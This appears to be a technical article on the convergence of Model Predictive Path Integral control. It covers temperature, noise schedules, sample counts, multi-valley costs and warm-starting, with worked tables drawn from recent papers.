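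A larger step size can also produce hard optimization at a mild temperature. The relaxed update moves the plan by η times the usual amount. In the quadratic example, η = 1/(1 − r) reaches u\* in one update for any λ. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* tested steps of this kind on a ten-step plan for a point mass moving along a line, with 1,000 samples per update. When L was small, about 0.1, a step of 1/L converged faster than the usual step of 1.

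### Steep and flat directions

A real plan has many dimensions, and the cost rarely curves equally in all of them. For example, the first steering command may affect the cost a lot and the last one hardly at all. Suppose hσ² equals λ in one direction and 0.01λ in another. Ten updates leave 0.1% of the distance to the optimum in the first direction and 91% in the second, where halving the distance takes 70 updates.

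The equivalent temperatures also differ between the two directions. Ten updates match one tilt at λ/1023 in the steep direction and one at about λ/10.5 in the flat direction, which is close to the λ/10 of exact tilting. A tilt hardly narrows the distribution in a flat direction, so it makes little difference whether the controller restores the width. Repeated MPPI therefore optimizes very hard where the cost is steep compared with λ/σ² and only mildly elsewhere, so it isn't equivalent to a single tilt at a lower temperature.

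Yi, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *CoVO-MPC*, proved the matrix version of this contraction, in what they describe as the first convergence analysis of MPPI. They write the cost as UᵀDU + Uᵀd, so that the curvature is 2D. As the number of samples goes to infinity, one update shrinks the distance to the optimum by at least the factor

‖ (2ΣD/λ + I)⁻¹ ‖.

With equal noise in every direction, this is r for the flattest direction. The theorem covers any linear system with a quadratic cost, including those whose dynamics change over time. It allows D to be positive semi-definite, but a completely flat direction would have a factor of exactly 1. A control cost rules this out by giving every direction some curvature.

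Their results for other costs are looser. If the cost is strongly convex but not quadratic, meaning that it curves upwards by at least β in every direction, the plan contracts towards a neighbourhood of the optimum that shrinks as λ/β falls. For nonlinear dynamics, they keep the contraction rate from the quadratic case and add an error term that depends on how far the system is from linear and has λ in its denominator. Lowering the temperature λ therefore speeds up the contraction but weakens the bound on the error.

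Because the rate depends on Σ as well as D, a designer can speed up convergence in flat directions by sampling more widely along them. Yi and colleagues look for the covariance that gives the fastest contraction while holding the determinant of Σ constant, which keeps the sampled volume the same. At low temperature, and with no prior knowledge of where the optimum lies, the best Σ is proportional to D^(−1/2). One sentence of their discussion describes the stretching the other way round, but the formula is clear. With this Σ, if curvatures differ by a factor of 100, the values of hσ² differ by a factor of only 10.

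The resulting controller did much better than standard MPPI at equal sampling volume. Its cost on a cart-pole task fell from 1.52 to 0.70. For a quadrotor following a zigzag path that it could not physically track, the mean error fell from 6.5 cm to 3.7 cm in simulation and from 15.5 cm to 8.4 cm on real hardware. The method has to compute the curvature of the cost, which requires a differentiable model and increased the online computation time from about 2 milliseconds to 9. Computing the covariances in advance, from a run with a simple controller, removed the extra online time and kept nearly all of the gain in simulation, but only about half of it on the real quadrotor.

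### Costs with more than one valley

Gradient descent usually stops in the valley where it starts. Sun, Jordana and colleagues, in *Consensus-based Optimization (CBO)*, group MPPI with gradient descent and call it local because it relies on estimating a gradient. *From Consensus-Based Optimization to Evolution Strategies* (Fornasier, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Massimo Fornasier co-wrote as he did the first paper, calls that view folklore and proves that MPPI can find the global minimum.

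The proof comes from consensus-based optimization, a different family of algorithms that dates from 2017. It keeps a swarm of candidate solutions and computes their average, weighted by exp(−S/λ). Each candidate drifts towards that average while random noise pushes it around. In the original version, the noise dies away as a candidate nears the average, and a small swarm can collapse onto one point before finding the minimum.

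Fornasier and colleagues instead keep the noise at a constant strength and hold the target still for a while rather than updating it continuously. The swarm then settles into a Gaussian centred on the target. If it settles completely before the target moves, the next target is the weighted average of a Gaussian centred on the last one. This limit, which they call consensus hopping, is the uncorrected MPPI update with equal noise in every direction.

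Their theorem gives each starting plan a threshold temperature below which the plan converges exponentially fast to a fixed point. This fixed point approaches the global minimum as the temperature λ goes to zero. The cost must be continuous, have a single lowest point, and grow about as fast as a quadratic far away. Because the threshold depends on the starting plan, the theorem does not provide one temperature that works for every starting plan.

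The local and global readings are compatible. Riedl, Klock and colleagues (2023), including Fornasier, had already interpreted consensus-based optimization as a randomized relaxation of gradient descent in *Gradient is All You Need?*. MPPI follows the gradient of the free energy, which depends on the cost everywhere the noise reaches. At low temperature, a few samples with very low cost can outweigh many mediocre ones. A cost with two valleys can therefore have a free energy with only one.

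Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, give a simple example:

S(u) = min{ u²/2, 1 + (u − 3)²/2 }.

The deeper valley has its bottom at 0 and the shallower one at 3, where the cost is 1. The tilted distribution consists of two truncated Gaussians, so its mean is easy to calculate. In the table, the plan starts at 4, on the far side of the shallower valley from the deeper one, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The figures are calculated here from the formula for S, and for the first two temperatures they agree with the runs Fiedler and Borghi describe.

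| λ | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 6 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 3.12 | 2.85 | 2.04 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 3.10 | 2.24 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/50 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At λ = 1, the plan passes through the shallow valley without stopping and is close to the global minimum after twelve updates. The first update has such a mild effect that the controller could be mistaken for one that only refines the nearest local solution. At λ = 1/50, one update brings the plan closer to the global minimum than twelve updates do at λ = 1. The result also depends on the width of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.35, the plan ends up in the shallow valley at the first three temperatures and escapes only when λ is below about 0.05.

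### Low temperature guarantees the global minimum

Fiedler and Borghi build on the consensus result and weaken its assumptions, crediting Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 with finding the weaker set. The cost must reach its minimum at some u\* and must not jump upwards right next to it. Outside any given distance from u\*, the cost must exceed the minimum by some positive amount. It may otherwise be arbitrarily jagged away from u\*, so sudden collision penalties are allowed. The assumptions exclude problems with two equally good routes around an obstacle, because the minimum must be unique.

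Their first theorem takes any radius r around u\* and any contraction factor ρ between 0 and 1. (This r is a distance, not the ratio used above.) It states that at every temperature below some threshold:

- an update from inside the ball of radius r stays inside it,
- an update brings any two plans in the ball closer together, by at least the factor ρ,
- the ball contains exactly one fixed point, and k updates leave at most ρ^k of the distance to it.

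As the temperature goes to zero, the fixed point approaches u\*. Fiedler and Borghi call this semi-global convergence. The same temperature works for every starting point within r, but a larger r may need a lower temperature.

The proof uses the convergence condition from the previous section, with CΣ⁻¹ in place of the ratio of variances, where C is again the covariance of the tilted distribution. At low temperature, the tilted distribution concentrates near u\*, even if the base distribution is centred far away. Once C is small compared with Σ for every plan in the ball, the update is a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a fixed point by a standard fixed-point theorem.

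The second theorem measures the distance to u\* itself instead of the distance to the fixed point. For any β > 0 and low enough λ,

‖U⁺ − u\*‖ ≤ β + ρ ‖U − u\*‖,

so after k updates the plan is within ρ^k times its original distance plus β/(1 − ρ). Here β bounds how far an update moves a plan that is already at u\*. The temperature that a given β requires does not depend on r.

Setting ρ = ½ and β = ε/4 gives the paper's Corollary 3. At low enough temperature, any start within r of u\* ends up within ε of it after ⌈log₂(2r/ε)⌉ updates and stays there. For example, getting from 10 units away to within 0.1 takes eight updates. The number of updates doesn't depend on the cost function or Σ.

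The temperature does depend on them. Corollary 4 works it out for a cost that is strongly convex within a distance R of u\*, with curvature at least m, and at least Δ above the minimum everywhere else. Up to logarithmic factors, it is enough for 1/λ to be of the order

d/(mε²) + (r + R)²/(Δσ²) + 1/(mσ²) + d/Δ,

where d is the number of dimensions in the plan and σ² the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The first term pays for accuracy. In d dimensions with curvature m, the tilt spreads over a distance of about √(dλ/m), and the proof needs this spread to be no larger than about ε. The second term pays for reach. Seen from a plan at distance r, the density near u\* is smaller by a factor of roughly exp(−r²/2σ²), and the cost advantage Δ has to make up for it through a factor of exp(Δ/λ).

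These thresholds can be extremely low. Fiedler and Borghi give an explicit one for linear systems with quadratic cost. Their bound requires λ to be below about 0.000003 for a plan with 200 dimensions, like the driving controller's, when the cost is UᵀDU + Uᵀd, the smallest eigenvalue of D is 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the target accuracy is 0.1. The exact calculation for a quadratic shows that a much larger λ is enough. With λ = 0.5, the distance to the optimum halves at every update even in the flattest direction, so eight updates bring the plan from 10 units away to within 0.04.

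The gap comes mostly from the first term, because the proof bounds the error of the mean by the spread of the tilt. On a quadratic, the errors on either side cancel, so the fixed point is exactly u\* at every temperature. Fiedler and Borghi say that a more tailored analysis is possible for quadratic costs, and they don't claim that users can easily find the constants for a real problem.

Because the thresholds are so low, the first update can make most of the progress. At λ = 0.000003, a single update of the quadratic example takes the plan from 10 units away from u\* to within 0.0001, so the other seven updates can change it very little. More generally, for any ball of starting plans and any target distance, there is a temperature at which one update from anywhere in the ball lands within that distance of u\*. Fiedler and Borghi see this as partly justifying the original practice of updating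 once per control step, but note that further updates can still improve the accuracy.

Low temperature and repetition both contribute, but the theorems mostly establish the effect of low temperature. The evidence for repetition comes from the quadratic calculation and from examples such as the λ = 1 row above, where the temperature is moderate and no single update comes near the minimum. For a general cost at moderate temperature, the available guarantee is that the free energy falls at every update, but the plan can still settle near a local minimum that is not the global one. Fiedler and Borghi expect that no reliable semi-global guarantee exists at moderate temperature without restricting the class of costs.

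## What keeps repeated MPPI short of the exact optimum

On a quadratic cost, repeated MPPI without the correction term converges to the exact optimum, but a controller on a real machine usually stops short of it. The sampling noise smooths the cost, the plan can settle in the wrong local minimum, a thousand samples give only a rough average, and the average of two good routes can be a bad one. Most of these problems shrink when the controller also reduces its sampling noise, as many planners do.

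The calculations below use α = 1 unless they say otherwise.

### Noise blurs the cost

The updates go downhill on the free energy, which smooths the cost over the sampling noise. A dip in the cost therefore has to be deep or wide to attract the plan. Suppose the cost is flat except for a dip of depth D, and a fraction p of the samples lands in it. Each of those samples weighs exp(D/λ) times as much as any other, so together they receive

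p e^(D/λ) / (1 − p + p e^(D/λ))

of the total weight. This share reaches one half when D is about λ log(1/p). Take a dip one-tenth of a noise standard deviation wide. If the plan already sits at its centre, the dip needs a depth of 3.2λ to win half the weight. From two standard deviations away it needs 5.2λ, and from four it needs 11.2λ.

The required depth falls as the plan gets closer, so repeated updates can pull the plan into a dip that had little effect on the first update. The next table shows this for a wide valley hu²/2 with hσ² = λ. The plan starts at the bottom of the valley, and a narrow dip in the valley's side wall runs from 1.95 to 2.05. Distances are in units of σ, and the calculation treats the sampling density as constant across the dip.

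| Dip's bottom below the valley floor | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2λ | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 4λ | 0.59 | 1.24 | 1.68 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 6λ | 1.51 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

In every row, the global minimum is in the dip. At 2λ, the plan stays near the valley floor, and even a plan that starts at the centre of the dip moves out. At 6λ, two updates move the plan into the dip.

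In the middle row, the dip gets 29% of the weight in the first update and 88% by the end, but the plan stops at 1.87, just outside the dip. The cost there is 1.75λ above the valley floor where the plan started. The free energy still fell at every update, as the theory requires, because a few very low-cost samples near a plan lower its free energy. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (Jordana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the free energy to risk-seeking control for this reason.

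The same dip would barely change a plain average of the cost over the noise. When sampling is centred on the dip, 4% of samples land in it and each saves 6λ, so the average falls by 0.24λ, while the valley wall at that point adds 2λ. Jordana and colleagues show the same contrast on a cost with a narrow global minimum and a wide local one. Plain averaging makes the two minima look about equally good, whereas the free energy clearly favours the global one.

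The softness that blurring adds is useful when a dip in the cost comes from a modelling error that affects only one precise control sequence. Blurring does not protect against an error that covers a wide region, and repeating the update weakens its protection against narrow errors.

Smooth costs have a milder version of the problem. At a plan where the updates stop, the slope of the cost, averaged over the tilted distribution, is zero. (This follows from integrating the derivative of the tilted density, which must give zero.) If the cost rises more steeply on one side of its minimum, the plan settles on the gentler side. For small offsets in one dimension, the distance from the minimum is about

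|S‴| / (2h) · λσ² / (λ + hσ²),

where S‴ is the third derivative of the cost at the minimum and h its curvature. The second factor is the variance of the tilted distribution, which is smaller than both σ² and λ/h. Lowering either the temperature or the noise therefore removes the offset.

A distant valley can also pull the plan away from the minimum. In Fiedler and Borghi's two-valley example, the deeper valley has its bottom at 0 and the shallower one at 3. With σ = 1, the updates settle at about 0.04 when λ = 1 and at about 0.004 when λ = 1/3. At the higher temperature, samples in the shallower valley still hold a little over 1% of the weight.

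### The wrong valley

In the same example, a plan that starts at 4 escapes the shallower valley with σ = 1, but with σ = 0.35 it stays there unless the temperature is very low. This is because fewer samples cross the ridge between the valleys, at 11/6, when the noise is narrower. Around a plan at 3, about one sample in eight lands beyond the ridge with σ = 1, compared with one in 2,300 with σ = 0.35, so most updates with 1,200 samples would include none at the narrower setting.

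Even with narrow noise, MPPI can move a plan differently from gradient descent. Starting at 2, just on the shallow valley's side of the ridge, gradient descent on the cost itself would reach 3. In Fiedler and Borghi's calculations with σ = 0.35, MPPI instead moves the plan across the ridge to the deeper valley at λ = 1/3 and λ = 1/8. At λ = 1, the pulls from both sides almost cancel, and twelve updates move the plan only from 2 to 1.97.

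These results assume exact expectations. A real controller estimates them from samples, so its updates are noisy, and the noise sometimes moves a plan out of a poor local minimum. Jordana and colleagues warn that using very many samples makes the update almost deterministic and so more likely to get stuck. They connect this with simulated annealing, which adds random noise to gradient descent and slowly reduces it. Under suitable conditions simulated annealing finds the global minimum, but they consider this result of limited practical use because it holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

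### Too few samples

A few samples often carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, 1/Σ(wⁿ)², is the standard measure of how many samples contribute. It equals N when all weights are the same and 1 when one sample has all the weight. The three-sample example from the first section has an effective sample size of 3.0 at λ = 10, 1.8 at λ = 1 and 1.0 at λ = 0.1. *Variance-Reduced Model Predictive Path Integral via Quadratic Model Approximation*, by Schramm, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues, reports an effective sample size of 1.1 for plain MPPI on a narrow two-dimensional valley with 100 samples, λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2.

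At that point the update moves the plan to the best of N samples. Predictive sampling, one of the simplest planners used in robotics, does this by design, and keeps the old plan if no sample is better.

Best-of-N has a limited divergence from its base, whatever the cost function. Rank every possible control sequence by cost, and let t be the fraction of the base distribution that is cheaper than a given one. The best of N samples has rank t with density N(1 − t)^(N−1), while a single sample has density 1. Averaging the log of this ratio gives

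KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

if the costs have no ties, and less if they do. For N = 1,200 this is 6.1 nats. The exact tilt has no such ceiling as λ falls. On a cost with a constant slope g, the exact update moves the plan by σ²g/λ, which grows without limit as the temperature drops. The best of 1,200 samples moves it by about 3.3σ on average.

The cap limits how far each update can move the plan from where that update started. Ten updates on the same slope move the plan 33σ, so a limited number of samples slows a low-temperature controller but does not stop it on a long slope.

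When the plan has many dimensions, however, a shortage of samples stops repeated MPPI near the optimum. In one dimension with hσ² = λ, the effective sample size at the optimum is about 0.866N. The factor multiplies across dimensions, so for 200 dimensions that each satisfy hσ² = λ it is 0.866²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. In practice, the best sample then takes most of the weight.

If a plan starts exactly at the optimum of this 200-dimensional cost, the best of 1,200 samples around it is still about 12σ away. Repeating the update moves the plan farther out. Each new sample adds a random step of about 14σ, mostly in directions that don't lower the cost, and picking the best of 1,200 offsets this only when the plan is far enough from the optimum for the cost to slope steeply. The two effects balance at about 29σ from the optimum, and the plan stays near that distance.

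Raising the temperature helps a lot. At λ = 10hσ², the effective sample size at the optimum is about 520. An exact update now closes only 9% of the remaining distance, but the error in the average is so much smaller that the plan hovers within about 1.4σ of the optimum. With a limited number of samples, then, the lowest temperature does not give the lowest cost. (Both distances are estimates, using normal approximations and a cost with the same curvature in every direction. Real costs are usually flat in most directions, so a real 200-dimensional plan is much easier than this one.)

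### How many samples a guarantee needs

Fiedler and Borghi extend their low-temperature theorems to finite samples. Their result applies to the same broad class of costs. For a low enough λ and any γ > 0, there is a constant C such that

N ≥ (K/δ) · C · exp(γ/λ)

samples per update are enough for all K updates to behave well with probability at least 1 − δ. The exponent γ can be as small as one likes, but a smaller γ needs a larger C.

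The proof relies on the fact that sampling error matters only relative to the remaining distance to the optimum. A rough average is good enough far from the optimum, and the controller needs precision only near the end. Sampling error still slows the guaranteed rate. In the finite-sample theorem, each update removes a quarter of the remaining distance instead of half, so getting from 10 units away to within 0.1 takes 19 updates instead of eight.

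The constants become explicit for a linear system with quadratic cost, where the plan has d = horizon × inputs dimensions. Write h_min and h_max for the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the cost matrix, r for the largest starting distance from the optimum and ε for the target accuracy. With equal noise in every direction, it is enough to have

1/λ > 192d/(h_min ε²) + 10/(h_min σ²)

and

N ≥ (12K/δ) · (1 + 2h_max σ²/λ)^(d/2) · exp(r²/(2σ²)).

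The required number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension d, which is the horizon times the number of inputs. One example has a single input, both eigenvalues equal to 1, σ = 0.5, a start within 1 unit of the optimum, a target of 0.1, and five updates that must all succeed with probability 95%.

| Horizon | Temperature must be below | Samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 870,000 |
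| 2 | 0.00003 | 170 million |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The last row requires too much computation for anyone to run. The numbers in the table are sufficient rather than necessary, and Fiedler and Borghi expect that sharper techniques would lower them for narrower classes of costs. The numbers are so large partly because the proof requires a very low temperature. But even at moderate temperatures, the effective sample size shrinks exponentially with dimension, so better constants would not remove the difficulty of sampling many steep directions at once.

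Derivatives, when available, offer a way around this limit. Schramm and colleagues fit a quadratic model to the cost at the current plan, combine it with the Gaussian, and sample from the result. The weights then correct only for the difference between the model and the true cost. In the narrow-valley example, this raised the effective sample size from 1.1 to 23.4. On a cart-pole swing-up with exact derivatives, the planner came within 10⁻⁴ of a reference optimum with as few as two samples per update, while plain MPPI converged much more slowly even with 1,024. Because the reference was a local optimum, these runs show that the planner can converge precisely within a valley, but not whether that valley was the best one.

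### Two good routes and a bad average

Fiedler and Borghi require a single best plan because MPPI can fail when several plans are equally good. They cite a 2026 method by Liu and colleagues for avoiding such failures around moving obstacles. Repeating the update can fix or cause this failure, depending on how wide the noise is.

In the earlier example, the obstacle has two narrow gaps at steering values +1 and −1. With α = 1, the update is U⁺ = tanh(U/σ²). When σ = 0.5, the plan moves off the obstacle and into a gap, as it did at α = 0.5. If 100 samples avoid the obstacle, a typical imbalance between the two gaps moves the plan to about 0.1, and three more updates bring it to 0.38, 0.91 and 1.00.

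When σ is 1 or more, the only fixed point is zero, so a plan that already goes through the right-hand gap gets worse with every update. At σ = 1.2, it moves from 1 to 0.60, 0.39, 0.27 and 0.18, and ends up pointing at the obstacle. The temperature has no effect because both gaps have the same cost and all other plans have zero weight.

A difference in cost brings the temperature back in. If the right-hand gap is cheaper by δ, the update becomes

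U⁺ = tanh( U/σ² + δ/(2λ) ).

At σ = 1.2 and δ = λ, the plan settles at 0.78, which still misses a narrow gap at 1. When δ = 6λ, it settles within about 0.001 of the gap's centre. Wide noise can help the plan escape a poor valley, but it can also leave the plan between two good ones unless the temperature λ is low compared with the difference in their costs.

Some planners avoid the issue by executing the best sample instead of the average. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, keep the best control sequences from each iteration in a buffer and return the first control of the best one. In *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025), executing the best trajectory instead of the average on a simulated legged robot lowered the cost of walking from 925 to 914 and of a handstand from 844 to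 812, and raised the jump height from 67.4 to 68.4 cm. Both versions succeeded in all ten runs of walking and of the handstand, so averaging did little harm on those tasks.

Returning the best sample also has a drawback, since it keeps all of that sample's random noise, much of which averaging would cancel. In the 200-dimensional example, the best of 1,200 samples drawn around the optimum was 12σ from it, while the average at a suitable temperature stayed within 1.4σ. Returning the best sample works better once the noise is narrow.

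### Cutting the noise and the temperature together

Homburger and colleagues prove that their fully corrected algorithm, which shrinks λ and Σ together, can reach the exact optimum of a deterministic control problem. Multiplying both by β² makes the tilted density proportional to

exp( −[ S(V) + ½ λVᵀΣ⁻¹V ] / (β²λ) ).

The expression in square brackets is a cost J that does not depend on β. It combines the original cost with a penalty on control effort. The factor β² appears only outside the brackets, where it lowers the temperature. As β falls, the density concentrates around the control sequence with the lowest J, and its mean approaches that sequence.

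Their theorem assumes that J is smooth, has one global minimum and curves upwards there, and that the problem has no constraints. Then the error in the controls is of order β² and the excess cost is of order β⁴. As in the offset formula above, the tilted distribution has a spread of order β, its errors on either side of the minimum mostly cancel, and the remaining error is proportional to its variance. The cost has zero slope at the minimum, so the excess cost scales with the square of the control error. Once β is small enough, halving β² cuts the control error to about half and the excess cost to about a quarter.

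Homburger and colleagues checked this on a one-dimensional cost with a second minimum only 0.25 above the global one. The errors followed the predicted rates once β was small enough that the second minimum no longer influenced the result. The theorem applies to exact expectations and does not account for sampling error.

A fixed base does not keep a controller soft if the temperature and the width of the base both fall. In the quadratic example, suppose hσ² = λ and u\* = 2σ at the start. The corrected update gives u\*/2 at every value of β, because the ratio λ/σ² never changes, and this plan is the exact minimizer of J. The Gaussian around it is 0.5 nats from the base in the first iteration and 256 nats from it in the tenth, when β² is 1/512. The penalty on control effort is unchanged, but the KL divergence from the base is no longer limited.

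Shrinking λ and the noise together also helps with the shortage of samples. Near the optimum, the plan's error is of order β² and the noise is of order β, so the samples stay well centred on the narrowing target. If λ shrinks while the noise stays wide, fewer and fewer samples land near the target.

Without the correction, the schedule matters even more. The table below shows ten updates on a quadratic cost, starting from hσ² = λ and computed with exact expectations.

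| Schedule | Distance to optimum left | Noise at the tenth update |
|---|---|---|
| λ and σ² constant | 0.1% | σ |
| σ² halves each time, λ constant | 21% | 0.04σ |
| σ² set to the tilt's variance, λ constant | 9% | 0.32σ |
| λ and σ² both halve each time | 0.1% | 0.04σ |

In the second row, the noise shrinks too fast. Each step's length is proportional to σ²/λ, so the steps add up to only 79% of the distance, however long the controller continues. The third row is the exact tilting from the previous section. Lowering λ along with the noise keeps the steps long and removes the smoothing.

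### Planners that adapt their noise

DIAL-MPC, a planner used for legged robots, starts with wide noise and narrows it over successive updates, so that it first finds a good region and then works out the details within it. *LP-MPPI* (2025) calls this "diffusion-style annealing", after the generative models that make images by gradually removing noise. It credits the annealing, along with splines, for the success of MPPI-based planners on hard tasks such as quadruped locomotion.

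Schramm and colleagues use the same order when they estimate their quadratic model from samples. On the Rastrigin function, a standard test cost covered in regular ripples, they start with a noise scale of 1.5, which averages out the ripples, and switch to 0.1 once the plan is near the centre. Three iterations of 100 samples each were enough. Starting with the small scale would have moved the plan into the nearest local minimum.

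Other planners use the samples to set the noise width. Jordana and colleagues derive MPPI-CMA, which uses the MPPI weights to update the covariance as well as the mean. It measures the spread of the samples around the old plan rather than the new one, so a large move in the mean can widen the noise. In the quadratic example with hσ² = λ, the noise widens when the plan is more than 1.4σ from the optimum and contracts when it is closer.

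They tested it on six simulated tasks, including a standing humanoid and a walking quadruped, with 2,048 samples per update. Plain MPPI needed different step sizes for different tasks. MPPI-CMA worked across the tasks with one setting, which moved the mean all the way to its new value and the covariance only a tenth of the way. The slow covariance update keeps the noise wide for longer, which avoids some of the slowdown in the third row of the table.

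Walker and colleagues also adapt the temperature λ, using a rule very like that of Trevisan and Alonso-Mora. Their planner makes three updates per control step and refits the variance of each control. When the noise narrows, the sampled costs become more alike, so the rule lowers λ as well. The planner therefore moves towards the last row of the table without a preset schedule, but it mixes each new mean and variance with the previous ones to prevent premature convergence.

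Adaptive importance sampling repeatedly reshapes the sampling distribution to draw more samples from the regions that matter most to the estimate. As before, whether this also moves the target depends on whether the weights fully correct for the change in distribution. *Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral Strategies* (2022) adds this kind of adaptation to each MPPI control step and reports better control with fewer samples in tests that include several simulated cars on a track. The advantage grew with the number of controls. Results also improved with each iteration, so the controller could stop whenever time ran out.

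### Elite samples in TD-MPC2

The most widely copied planner of this family in reinforcement learning comes from *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (TD-MPC; Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022), which pairs it with a learned model of the environment. The planner keeps only the k samples with the highest predicted return, called the elites, and gives them exponential weights. It then sets the mean and standard deviation of every control to the elites' weighted mean and standard deviation. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) keeps this planner, improves the model, and uses one set of hyperparameters for 104 tasks.

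The planner in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) defaults to six iterations, a horizon of three steps, 512 samples, 64 elites, and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 2. The paper gives the temperature as 0.5, but the TD-MPC formula multiplies the return by this number, so it corresponds to λ = 2.

When the planner keeps only the best eighth of its samples, raising the temperature λ can make each update only so mild. Even at infinite λ, where all the kept samples have equal weight, the selected distribution has eight times the base density in the best region and zero elsewhere. With many samples, its KL divergence from the base is log 8, or about 2.1 nats. Exponential weights can only increase this divergence, so this is the minimum per update at any λ.

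The selection also depends only on the ranking of the samples. When the noise narrows and the costs become nearly equal, ordinary MPPI weights flatten out and progress slows. The best eighth remains the best eighth, so selection has the effect of lowering λ automatically. For a single control planned three steps ahead, with a quadratic cost that curves equally in each direction and a plan already at the optimum, selection alone multiplies the standard deviation by about 0.37 per iteration. It falls from 2 to 0.74, 0.28 and 0.10, and reaches the lower limit of 0.05 on the fourth of the six iterations. (This leaves out the exponential weights and any limits on the controls.)

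Hansen and colleagues set that lower limit because, while developing the original planner, they found that the standard deviation shrank at very different rates in different tasks, and that small values could leave the plan in a poor local optimum. They reduce the limit gradually during training and begin each control step with wide noise again. TD-MPC2 also draws its action from the final Gaussian instead of executing the mean, so some randomness reaches the environment however much the six iterations narrow the distribution.

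## Carrying the plan from one control step to the next

A controller that updates its plan once per control step still repeats the update, because each step starts from the previous step's plan. With a horizon of 100 steps, every control goes through about 100 updates before the machine executes it. The optimum moves during these updates, so the plan lags behind it. The size of the lag depends on how fast the optimum moves and how much of the gap the controller closes in each step.

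The calculations below use α = 1, exact expectations and the quadratic cost from the earlier sections unless they say otherwise.

### Shift, refill and sample again

After the last update of a control step, a warm-started controller does four things:

1. It executes the first control of the plan.
2. It moves every other control forward by one slot.
3. It fills the empty last slot.
4. It reads the new state and samples around the shifted plan.

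For example, a controller with the plan (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) executes 0.4 and carries over (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, ?). *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control* (Wagener, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) calls steps 2 and 3 the shift operator and gives two ways to fill the last slot: copy the neighbouring control, here 0.1, or insert a default value such as zero. The printed algorithm of Williams and colleagues leaves the choice to an initialization function.

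The shift makes sense because two consecutive planning problems share every control except the first of the old problem and the last of the new one. A good plan for the old problem should then be almost as good for the new one. Williams and colleagues consider this reuse "key to achieving a high level of performance".

### Counting the updates

A control enters the plan in the last of the H slots. At each control step, the controller updates it K times, then shifts it one slot forward. By the time the machine executes it from the first slot, the control has gone through H·K updates.

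The number of updates per control step is a poor guide to how many times a controller has optimized the action it takes. The driving controller plans 2.5 seconds ahead at 40 Hz, so H is 100. It makes one update per control step, which is why Fiedler and Borghi call the algorithm the "single-step variant", but each steering command has gone through 100 updates by the time it reaches the servo. The TD-MPC2 planner described earlier makes six updates per step over a horizon of three steps, so each action goes through only 18.

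The count matters because the driving controller applies almost none of the correction term, so its updates compound.

The early updates among a control's 100 close a smaller fraction of the remaining distance to the optimum than the later ones. When the control is at the far end of the horizon, it affects only the last moment of the predicted trajectory, so the cost hardly depends on it. As a rough illustration, suppose that hσ² grows in equal steps from 0.01λ in the last slot to λ in the first, and that controls don't interact. The first update then closes 1% of the remaining distance and the hundredth closes half. If the optimum stays still, 59% of the original distance is left after 10 updates, 5% after 25, and less than 0.002% after 50, which is 1.25 seconds before execution.

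In a direction where hσ² stays at 0.01λ throughout, 37% of the distance remains at execution, the same fraction that a single tilt at about λ/170 would leave.

### Two ways to fill the last slot

If the controller fills the last slot with a fixed value, each new control starts afresh and goes through at most H·K updates. If it copies the neighbouring slot instead, the new control starts from an already updated value. That value was in the last slot one step earlier, where it also started as a copy, and so on back to when the controller was switched on. At 40 Hz with one update per step, the value in the last slot has been through 2,400 updates after a minute.

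The extra updates make little difference on a cost with a clear minimum, because the value settles. They matter if the cost keeps sloping in one direction, which could happen over a wide range if, for example, a learned model overrates full throttle. Suppose the slope moves the control in every slot by 0.02σ per update. With a fixed refill, the machine executes controls 2σ from the default, however long it runs. With copying, the controls are 48σ from the default after a minute, unless they reach the actuator limits first.

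A fixed refill therefore limits how much pressure can build up on any one control, but the default may be a poor guess. Zero input is a bad starting point for a hovering drone, which needs steady thrust, so copying works better there. A fixed refill also doesn't restore softness by itself, because 100 updates are enough to reach the optimum in the steeper directions.

### Following a moving optimum

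In practice, the optimum for the remaining controls moves from one control step to the next. A gust or a bump changes the state, the model turns out to be slightly wrong, and the horizon extends one step further to include a new piece of road. The rest of an optimal plan would still be optimal one step later if the model were perfect, nothing disturbed the machine, and the horizon covered everything that mattered.

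Suppose this moves the optimum by δ per control step, always in the same direction. If the plan was a distance e from the optimum, the distance grows to e + δ. The controller then makes K updates, each of which multiplies it by the contraction factor r, so

e⁺ = r^K (e + δ).

Setting e⁺ equal to e gives the steady error

e = r^K δ / (1 − r^K).

Disturbances usually push in different directions and partly cancel. If the movements are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation δ, the plan's error has standard deviation r^K δ / √(1 − r^(2K)).

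| r | K | Error when the optimum drifts steadily | Typical error when it moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | δ | 0.58δ |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.016δ | 0.016δ |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9δ | 2.06δ |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1.13δ | 0.63δ |

With r = 0.5, one update per step keeps the plan within one step's movement of the optimum, and six updates almost remove the error. With r = 0.9 and one update per step, the plan trails the optimum by nine steps' movement.

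The formula for the steady error assumes many updates. For a control that starts at a fixed value and remains in the plan for H steps, the starting distance still contributes r^(HK) times its original size. With r = 0.9 and 100 updates, this factor is less than 0.003%, so the formula is almost exact by the time the control is executed.

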